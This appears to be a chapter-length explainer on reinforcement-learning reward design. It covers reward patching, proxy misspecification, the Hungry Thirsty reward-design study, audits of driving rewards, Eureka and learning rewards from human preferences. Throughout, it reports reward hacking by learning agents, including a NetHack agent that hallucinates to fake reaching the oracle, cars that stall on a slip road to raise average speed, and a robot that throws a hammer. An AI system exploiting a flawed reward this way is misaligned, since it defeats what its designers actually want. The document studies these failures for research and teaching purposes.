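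In the end, the stacking policy succeeded from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starts. Irpan guesses from the reward's many terms and coefficients that it took a lot of time to design.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of that work. They started each attempt at a random point in a run by an already trained controller, and the plain reward for a finished stack was then enough. The arm learned the task within 1 million steps, compared with just under 10 million when learning from scratch with the longer reward. This method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do at least part of the task. More recently, Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023) report in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* that real robots learned to stack varied shapes from camera images, without a simulator or demonstrations.

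Irpan tells of a researcher who was training a simulated robot hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, with a reward for how far the nail went in. The robot punched the nail in with its own limbs. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer and retrained the robot, which then picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

Irpan heard this story in a talk and says he hasn't seen a video of it, so it is weak evidence that events happened exactly this way. It is still a useful example because the robot achieved the outcome that the original reward measured, but the researcher also wanted it to use the hammer, which is a requirement about method. On a real machine, that requirement would make sense because punching nails would probably damage the hand. A penalty based on damage to the hand would measure that problem directly and discourage punching, but it wouldn't stop the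 robot from throwing the hammer.

### How terms interact

The effect of a reward term depends on the other terms and on the rules of the task. Irpan recounts another second-hand story, about a coworker who was training an agent to move around a room. Going out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Inside the room, penalties were common and positive rewards were hard to get, so the agent learned to leave at once and finish with a total reward of 0. A designer who keeps adding penalties can create the same problem, because each one makes it more attractive to stop early or do nothing.

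A stranger interaction appeared in agents that played NetHack, a video game about exploring a dungeon full of monsters. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) wanted to give such agents some common sense. They had the language model Llama 2 compare game messages, such as "The door opens.", two at a time and choose the better sign of progress. They then trained a network to predict these choices and used its output as a reward.

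On its own, this reward produced sensible play. The agents killed more monsters, gained more experience, lived longer and even scored higher than agents trained on the game's score. Agents trained on the score killed the pet that accompanies the player 99.4 per cent of the time, because killing it earns points. Agents trained on Llama's judgements killed it about a third of the time, though this figure varied widely.

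Klissarov and colleagues then added Llama's reward to a task reward from the game environment, which gave the agent 50 for reaching the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained on the task reward alone made no meaningful progress, but those trained on both rewards succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. No earlier method had been reported to make meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

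But when Klissarov and colleagues looked at how the agents played, they found that the agents almost never left the first level. An agent would survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then kill it and eat the corpse. A hallucinating NetHack player sees monsters as other creatures and characters. The agent would then stay near a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

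Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can produce acceptable behaviour separately but unwanted behaviour together. The task reward was already faulty, because it checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle. It produced acceptable behaviour by itself only because an agent trained on it alone was too unskilled to exploit the fault. With Llama's reward added, the agent learned to fight and survive well enough to carry out the trick.

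Small changes removed the behaviour. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama without changing their meaning much, the agents learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real oracle. In a separate experiment they kept the original wording but patched the reward to count a success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. The agents could still complete the task, though less often. The result with the reworded instructions suggests that a designer could easily test a faulty reward, see good behaviour, and never learn about the fault.

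### What happens to the things left out

The cleaning robot broke pots because the reward left them out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves that optimising an incomplete reward can drive the true return arbitrarily low, and traces how the damage builds up.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its owners care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The owners reward only revenue and engagement.

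Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system moves attention evenly towards the two rewarded attributes, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20, the best possible. But the system is rewarded only for revenue and engagement, so it keeps going until they reach about 7.1 each and the others fall to 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1.

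The owners would have seen real improvement at first, so a brief test would have given them good reason to approve the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, the decline eventually comes whichever attributes the owners leave out and whichever optimisation method the system uses. How bad it gets depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall. The harm from breaking a plant pot is limited because it can only break once, whereas a community's well-being can probably get much worse.

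The paper also proves that patching can help. Suppose the person can change the reward at regular intervals, and each time she rewards the attributes that currently give her the most extra value for the resources they use. Every small step then makes her better off. In the example, she would reward revenue and engagement at the start, when they are at 1, and stop when all four values reach 5. A fixed reward goes wrong here because it keeps favouring the same attributes after the balance of values has changed.

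This guarantee has demanding conditions. The person must know what she currently values most, including attributes that are hard to measure. The system must act slowly compared with how fast she reacts, and it must not interfere when she changes the reward. It must also be efficient, lowering a neglected attribute only to raise a rewarded one. An inefficient system could do enormous damage for a tiny gain, and in the worst case her best option would be to switch it off immediately.

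### Stronger learners and the same reward

A patch that works for one learner may fail for a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards and a formula for each true objective. They trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents on both the proxy and the true objective.

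Some of the proxies gave the right attributes the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in too small an area. The main experiments varied the size of the neural network. Depending on the task, the largest network was between a hundred and ten thousand times as big as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true objective. In four of those five, the decline was sudden, because above a certain size the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

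In one task, an agent controlled cars that were meant to join a motorway. The true objective was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. Suppose there are 20 cars. If one stops and the other 19 travel at 60 kilometres an hour, the average is 57. If that car merges and everyone slows to 50, the average is 50. The proxy therefore gives a higher reward for leaving one passenger stuck on the slip road.

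Pan and colleagues also varied other aspects of the agents' ability. In the traffic task, giving an agent finer control over its acceleration left its proxy reward about the same but lowered its true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. Using larger networks with this proxy did not lower the true reward. During longer training, however, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell, so a designer who stopped early would have been satisfied with the proxy.

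The remaining four proxies show that a stronger learner doesn't always produce worse results under a faulty reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true objective was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. But some agents earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

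Pan and colleagues wrote the faulty proxies themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. At least one of the five is also open to dispute. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the risk to the patient's health and the "true" objective was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive, and many patients would consider that an improvement.

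Choosing a proxy that is correlated with the true objective does not always prevent agents from exploiting it. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in all but one of the tasks they checked, yet agents still exploited proxies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point in theory for rewards learned from people's preferences. It models such a reward as a mixture of what people really find acceptable and a spurious feature that the preference data also favoured. In one of its examples, training lowers the rate of acceptable results even though the reward had seemed a good predictor of them.

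The later NetHack experiments varied the ability of the language model that supplied the judgements, not the size of the agent. Agents completed the oracle task much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with the 7- and 13-billion versions. The agents trained with the largest model succeeded mostly by hallucinating, so better judgements about the game seem to have made the exploit more common. This is only one task, and on another, reaching the third level of the dungeon, larger models simply gave better results.

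Krakovna and colleagues conclude that designers need to specify tasks more accurately as learning algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. By 2020 they had collected around 60 examples of loopholes. These examples show how varied the faults are, but not how common they are, because the collection leaves out runs where the reward worked.

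### When patching ends

Patching can end if there are few possible strategies. In noughts and crosses, a designer who wants to stop a program from playing in the centre can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same purpose. Chess has far too many positions for this, but Arbital's article points out that a chess program can have an exact definition of winning. Its designers therefore don't need endless corrections to specify which moves are good. By contrast, a robot cleaning a flat has countless options, and its owner can't easily write down everything she cares about.

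The designer must also be able to see the faults. Anyone watching a video can tell that a robot has tipped over a brick or thrown a hammer. The fault in the oracle task was harder to see, because the success rate looked excellent until somebody examined the play. Pan and colleagues tried to automate this kind of check by comparing each new policy's actions with those of a policy people had already approved. The simplest measure of their detectors is how often they rate a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, which guessing would get right 50 per cent of the time. Every detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tests, although the best results were close to 90.

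Patching a reward is easier if the learner is limited. A designer who trains one kind of network for a fixed time needs to remove only the faults that this network can learn to exploit in that time. The brick-stacking reward worked, but it only had to work for one arm, two bricks and attempts lasting 7.5 seconds. If the designer later uses a larger network, trains for longer or gives the robot new abilities, she has to test the reward again, including the parts she has already patched.

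## What happens when experts tune rewards by trial and error

A designer who patches a reward usually tests each version only on the learner she is training. Booth and colleagues studied whether a reward tuned this way also suits other learners, and whether it still describes the task the designer had in mind. They needed a task with an exact true objective, so they chose a very small one called Hungry Thirsty.

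The agent moves around a square grid, four or six cells wide, with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The true objective is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

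A reward function for this task is four numbers, which are, in order, the rewards for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true objective is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer can try to speed up learning by changing the numbers to encourage drinking.

### The same reward with a different learner

Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values from −1 to 1. They threw out the rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. Then they changed one setting, trained all the agents again and compared the two rankings.

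They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of rewards that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
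| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the other four pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

The learning rate sets how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates. PPO, A2C and DDQN are algorithms that train neural networks, and DDQN is in three of the other four pairs. These algorithms are much slower, so Booth and colleagues tried them on only 107 rewards, all written by people in the study described below.

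If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.07 means that the two settings rank about 53.5 per cent of pairs of rewards in the same order, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Results for some individual rewards changed dramatically. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents spent roughly 43 to 51 of the 200 steps fed when the discount factor was 0.8, but only 2 to 10 when it was 0.99.

These results probably overstate the problem. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward, as Knox points out in his lecture slides, so some of the disagreement arises because the agents had different tasks. The ranking also mixes how quickly an agent learns with how well it eventually performs. If most of the 5,196 combinations work about equally badly, their order is mostly due to chance. The comparisons between algorithms use rewards that people wrote, but too few to measure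 a weak correlation precisely.

One result supports using simple rewards. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was [0, 0, 1, 1], which is the true objective without any hints.

### Thirty people with an hour each

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. The study called the participants experts, though passing one in-depth course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify. They were 17 doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher, five master's students and seven undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while talking through what they were doing. The ten whose agents performed best would get an extra $10.

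None of the experts needed to shape the reward, because every available algorithm could learn from the unshaped reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Even so, 97 per cent of them shaped it. They tried about four different rewards each on average.

Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards by calculating the best policy under each one and counting the steps for which it kept the agent fed. Because this test involves no learning, a failure means that the reward itself is wrong. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 per cent did, even though the world had at most 36 cells.

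The food and water appeared in random places on the grid each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained four agents might never have seen the hardest layout. That is a fair excuse, but designers of real robots also test in only some of the situations the robots will meet.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means tuning a reward so closely to one learner that it works worse with others. They selected the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, then retrained DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward these participants had tried. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. Participant P20 had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept a DDQN agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept it fed for about 0.2.

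This test is rather harsh, because it leaves out the algorithm and settings that the participant chose to go with the reward, and losing under any one of three algorithms counts as overfitting. P20's final reward may have worked well in P20's own setup, but someone who copied it into a different setup would have got unexpectedly poor results.

### The agent that drinks forever

Participant P25 gave a reason for each reward. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1. Being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger, so the agent gets 0.3 when it is only hungry and −0.35 when it is only thirsty. Being both hungry and thirsty is worst, so it gets −1. Each comparison sounds sensible, but under [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] the best policy is to go to the water and drink until the episode ends, without ever eating.

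To see why, suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, in opposite corners of the smaller grid. An agent that drinks at every step is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 each time, or 60 over a whole episode. If it sets off for the food instead, it has only a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty. Even when it does arrive in time, the trip pays badly:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
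|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eat, on average, until thirst strikes | 9 | 9 |
| Eat once more and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

Drinking for the same 29 steps earns 8.7. A trip is even worse if the agent gets thirsty on the way out, because it has to turn back without eating.

Cutting the 0.3 to 0, so that standing at the water earns nothing, isn't enough. A successful trip then totals −0.35, so staying at the water is still better. The designer also has to remove the −1 for being hungry and thirsty. She meant it to discourage a bad state, but it mainly penalizes every walk back from the food. With both numbers at 0, a successful trip earns 8.65 and the agent goes to eat.

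If the food is only three steps away, P25's original reward gives 6.85 for a successful trip of 17 steps and 5.1 for drinking over the same 17 steps. A designer who tested only that layout could see the agent eat and conclude that the reward was fine.

P25 had ranked the four states by how good each one is, and 83 per cent of the participants said something similar. But the learner maximises the sum of rewards, so how long the agent can stay in each state and how much reward it loses in reaching the next one also matter. Booth and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the faulty rewards was rating states individually without adding up the results. They note that Knox and Peter Stone had found the same habit in 2015 among non-experts who trained a learner by giving it feedback.

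Only 30 per cent of participants talked about how rewards accumulate, and doing so didn't always prevent failure. Participant P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But P23's own reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

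Hints can still be useful in this world. In an earlier, continuing version of the task, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found that the best reward was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. The agent gets 0.04 more for being only hungry than for being both hungry and thirsty, which is a small hint that it should drink, whereas the difference in P25's reward is 1.3.

Booth and colleagues, like Knox, recommend writing the reward function twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. They also say that their evidence comes from a single task, chosen because its true objective is easy to write down. Their method of checking rewards wouldn't work in the many real tasks where nobody can write down the true objective.

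*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score to help people notice such faults before any training. The score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, measures how closely a reward's ranking of whole runs matches a person's ranking of the same runs. It was tested with only eleven practitioners, who chose between ready-made rewards for a modified Hungry Thirsty instead of writing their own. Many of the rewards came from the collection that Booth and colleagues had published. Having the score raised the practitioners' success rate by 41 per cent. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies the same score to tuning rewards by hand and to learning them.

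### What published driving rewards get wrong

Driving has no agreed true objective, so nobody can mark a driving reward right or wrong as Booth and colleagues did. But people agree about some comparisons, and a reward that gets those wrong is faulty. Knox and colleagues used this idea to examine 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they found in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from specialist venues. They studied ten closely, and usually had to ask the researchers for details that the papers left out.

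They put the rewards through eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first five has a problem, and failing one of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints about behaviour, with no reason to think them harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Order of preference | A higher return for a drive that everyone agrees is worse | 7 of 9 rewards failed |
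| Tolerance of risk | A higher return for dangerous driving than for staying parked | 9 of 9 failed |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No disastrous cases, one mild one |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about is absent | 10 of 10 failed |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same thing | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the learner does well | All 8 teams that described their process |
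| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 failed |

Checking whether a reward function ranks outcomes in the order people prefer takes only addition. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car. One reward function they tested came from the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for each unit of collision damage, 2 if the car is entirely on the pavement and 2 if it is entirely in the wrong lane.

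Knox and colleagues estimate that, on a one-kilometre route, the crashing car gets 500 points for distance and 3 for reaching 60 kilometres an hour. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane. The penalty for the crash only cancels the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, so the car's return is about 501. The parked car gets 0, and a car that arrives safely gets 1,003.

A designer could patch this by raising the collision penalty to 600. The crash would then have a return of −99, and the reward would pass. But any trip could end in a crash, and with that penalty, driving still has a higher average return than staying parked as long as at least about one trip in 11 succeeds.

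To check risk, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash under each reward before parking became the better choice, and compared the results with accident rates for human drivers. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scores better than parking until the car crashes about once per kilometre. They roughly estimated that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. To hold a car to even that teenage rate on one-kilometre trips, the CARLA reward would need a collision penalty of about 2 million.

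An agent that is just learning to drive crashes constantly, so a large crash penalty could easily teach it to stand still. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think designers can avoid it by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by raising the penalty gradually during training. The final penalty should reflect how bad a crash is, which doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives.

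The checks are easier to fail than they may sound. They rest on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. Policies trained on these rewards didn't necessarily drive unsafely. Under the CARLA reward, a safe arrival is still worth twice as much as a crash halfway, so a skilful learner has a good reason not to crash. The missing penalty matters when the safer choice earns less reward, for example when the car could get further by taking a risk or when it should refuse to set off.

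Knox and colleagues object to trial-and-error design partly on principle. The reward defines the problem, so changing it until a program succeeds doesn't show much. They also suspect that designers train the final policy for longer than the policies they used for tuning, so nobody has tested the reward under the final training conditions. They approve of trial and error when a designer tunes shaping that she keeps separate from the true reward, or when she corrects the reward because she has learned something about what she wants from a policy's behaviour.

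Their survey also contains some evidence in favour of tuning. They found no cars driving in circles to collect points, and they think the designers had probably spotted such behaviour and changed the reward. The one loophole they report is a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, although the best racing line would have moved from side to side. Trial and error seems to remove the faults that show up in a video. It is less likely to correct the penalty for crashing, because a car that seldom crashes in testing looks the same whether the penalty is right or far too low.

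Rewarding only outcomes is also difficult, because outcomes are hard to put into numbers. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway would then score the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although the researchers would much rather use the second. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would at least put all the terms in the same units. This has precedent even for deaths, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

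### Long rewards that worked

Some of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning used rewards that break Sutton and Barto's rule. In 2019, OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a complicated video game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its reward as a weighted sum of about 20 terms, including gold, experience, health, destroyed towers and winning. People who knew the game chose the terms and weights near the start of the project and later made only small changes.

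One of the terms was a penalty for killing an enemy hero. A kill already brings a lot of gold and experience, which the reward counts separately, so the penalty reduces the total. The penalty worked, and it corrects the kind of double counting that the check for redundant outcomes is meant to find.

OpenAI had also trained agents for a one-against-one version of the game on wins and losses alone. These agents learned about ten times more slowly than those trained with shaping and levelled off at a semi-professional standard, below the best shaped agent. The simple reward therefore worked to some extent even in a game with thousands of decisions, but the shaped reward was clearly better.

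Walking robots are another success for weighted sums. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot with a nine-term reward. Two terms rewarded it for moving and turning at the speeds its operator requested. The others mostly discouraged bouncing, jerky movement, high motor forces and collisions, though one encouraged longer steps because they looked better. Training in simulation on one graphics processor took under four minutes for flat ground and about 20 for rough ground. The policy then worked on a real robot.

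Rewards for humanoid robots have often needed 20 terms or more, but recent work has started to cut the number. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer than ten terms to train walking policies that worked on real humanoids. Careful tuning of the learning algorithm and training in thousands of simulations at once also helped make this possible. Other teams replace many of the terms with recordings of human movement for the robot to follow. Even the shorter reward isn't simple in Sutton and Barto's sense, because it still specifies how the robot should hold its body and place its feet.

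These projects had advantages that P25 lacked. A Dota team either wins or loses, and anyone can see a robot fall over, so the designers could judge each policy without relying on its return. They could also test many policies quickly, and they didn't need the reward to work for every possible learner. A reward that favoured a slightly wrong style of walking did little harm. None of this holds for a car whose worst mistakes are rare and fatal. Researchers also publish the rewards that worked, so we know that long rewards can work but not how many attempts failed.

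### Rewards written by language models

Tuning rewards by trial and error is repetitive, and researchers have long tried to automate it. By 2010, they were using artificial evolution to search for better rewards in environments such as Hungry Thirsty. Language models made the search much more flexible because they can write rewards as code, including terms that nobody listed in advance.

The best-known system is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in *Eureka: Human-Level Reward Design via Coding Large Language Models* (2023). The researchers give the language model GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a short description of the task. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each. The system then selects the best policy using a separate task score, such as how far the robot ran. GPT-4 receives the reward function that produced this policy, along with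 a record of how the value of each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions. After five rounds it has written 80 reward functions, while the participants in Hungry Thirsty wrote about four each.

Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. But Eureka had an important advantage over most designers because it was given the task score. It finds a reward that a learner can learn from when the true objective is already available as a formula, and it cannot detect anything that the formula leaves out.

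Ma and colleagues used Eureka to generate a reward for a simulated humanoid whose task score was its running speed. The humanoid ran fast but awkwardly. After a person described what was wrong with the gait, GPT-4 revised the reward, and the humanoid ran more slowly and steadily. Of 20 people who compared the two gaits, 15 preferred the slower one. DrEureka, a 2024 version for real robots, also instructs the language model to include reward terms for safe behaviour, because a policy that runs fast in a simulator can easily damage a real machine.

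Automated tuning can also overfit. Eureka keeps whichever reward gives the best result with a particular algorithm and training time. Participants in Hungry Thirsty chose rewards the same way and ended up with ones that suited one learner. Booth and colleagues had already warned that such systems usually fix the reward before tuning everything else, and that it may be better to tune them together. Testing 80 rewards instead of four should make a reward like P25's less likely to be selected, provided the tests include the layouts where it fails. But it also makes the search more likely to find a reward that raises the task score in a way nobody wanted.

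Later systems change how the search works or who judges the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites RF-Agent, in which a language model explores a branching tree of revisions and can return to an earlier version when a line of changes stops helping. It also cites REvolve, which uses human preferences instead of a formula to score the task. People watch pairs of videos of the trained policies and say which they prefer, and the language model revises the rewards behind the preferred policies. The final reward is still code that a designer can read and check term by term.

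## Learning the reward from people's judgements and behaviour

REvolve uses people's choices between videos to decide which written rewards to keep. A designer can instead train a reward model on such choices, without writing a reward. This suits tasks where people recognise good behaviour but can't define it in code. Most people can tell a clean backflip from a clumsy one, but few could write a formula for the difference in terms of joint angles and speeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear which function to use.

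A learner may need thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much for a person to watch and score. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's judgements of less than 1 per cent of the learner's behaviour, then used the model to score the rest.

### From a choice between clips to a reward

Training starts with a policy that acts at random. The program cuts its recorded behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better clip, rates them equal, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them.

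The reward model is a neural network that takes what the learner observed and did at one step and outputs a number. Adding these numbers over a clip gives the clip's total, R. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the totals of clips A and B into a predicted probability that the person prefers A:

P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

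Suppose a one-legged robot is learning to do backflips, and a person compares two clips of it. In clip A it tips over backwards and lands badly, and in clip B it hops on the spot. Each clip has three steps here to keep the sums short, although the real ones had between 15 and 60. The reward model gives the steps in A 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a total of 1, and the steps in B 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, a total of 2. It therefore predicts a 27 per cent probability that the person will choose A. She chooses A, because the robot at least started to turn over.

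The loss measures how badly the model predicted her answer. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave her choice, here −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If she had chosen B, the loss would have been 0.31. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, which raises the total for A and lowers the total for B. If the totals become 1.6 and 1.4, the predicted probability of A rises to 55 per cent and the loss falls to 0.60. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two totals are equal.

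One comparison doesn't show which part of clip A she liked. But over hundreds of comparisons, the clips people choose contain more steps in which the robot rotates backwards, so the network learns to give those steps higher rewards.

People also make mistakes, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10 per cent chance that any answer is random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 per cent. Suppose the model scores one clip 10 points higher than the other, and the person chooses the lower-scoring clip by mistake. The loss is then about 3. Without the allowance, it would be about 10, and training would change the network a lot to fit the mistake.

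Because the clips are equally long and only the difference between totals matters, adding 5 to the reward for every step would not change any of the predictions. The comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the reward. This could cause trouble in a task that can end early, as in the maze where a bonus for every step encouraged the robot to stay inside. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings, but for a different reason. An episode that stops when the robot falls gives the learner a clue about the task.

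The learner trains on the reward model's output with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. As its behaviour changes, the program shows people new clips and trains the reward model on their answers. New clips are needed because an improving policy soon reaches situations that the early ones didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, a learner playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

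They also tried to make each question more useful by training three reward models on different samples of the answers and asking people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the built-in reward, including the on-screen score, from the learner and used it to measure the results. They also trained learners on artificial labels, where a program always chose the clip with the higher built-in reward, so human error couldn't explain any failures by those learners.

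With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the built-in reward. Human labels were usually a little less useful than artificial ones. With 1,400 artificial labels, the learned reward worked slightly better than the built-in reward it was trained to imitate. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model rewards behaviour that usually comes before a built-in reward, so the learner gets useful feedback sooner.

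On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did much better than artificial ones. The labellers were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less than the labellers' choices.

The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, a learner that starts at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom scores. Labellers tended to prefer any progress towards passing one, which in effect shaped the reward. The learner trained on their comparisons did better than the same type of algorithm trained on the game's score. A different algorithm did about as well from the score alone, so the score was a usable reward that the first algorithm had difficulty learning from.

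In Breakout and Space Invaders, even learners trained on artificial labels never caught up with those trained on the score, so the method itself must have reduced performance. In Qbert, learners with artificial labels eventually did almost as well as those trained on the score, but the learner with human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of this game may be too confusing to judge. They also ran each task with human labels only once, so small differences between the results could be due to chance.

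The backflip had no built-in reward. The robot learned it from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with a reward the researchers wrote by hand in two hours. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on the robot's height, the effort of its motors and its backward movement. This also produced a backflip, but one that OpenAI considered much less elegant. The comparison between the two rewards is informal, and the researchers made the judgements for the learned reward themselves.

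For most of the standard tasks, paid contractors provided the labels by following written instructions. For a one-legged robot that had to travel to the right, they were to choose the clip in which its centre moved further right, and to use height only to break a tie. For Space Invaders, the instructions described shooting an enemy as good and getting shot as "very bad". Somebody who can write these instructions has already specified much of the reward. The backflip is therefore better evidence for the method, although two hours' work produced a usable reward formula for that task too.

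These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the method became best known for training chatbots. For a chatbot, a person compares two answers to the same question instead of two clips, and the reward model scores each complete answer. The formula and the loss stay the same. An online summary of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* traces OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT to the 2017 approach. The general method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and an encyclopaedia article of the same name lists it among the most widely used ways of training on human feedback.

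### Inferring a reward from behaviour

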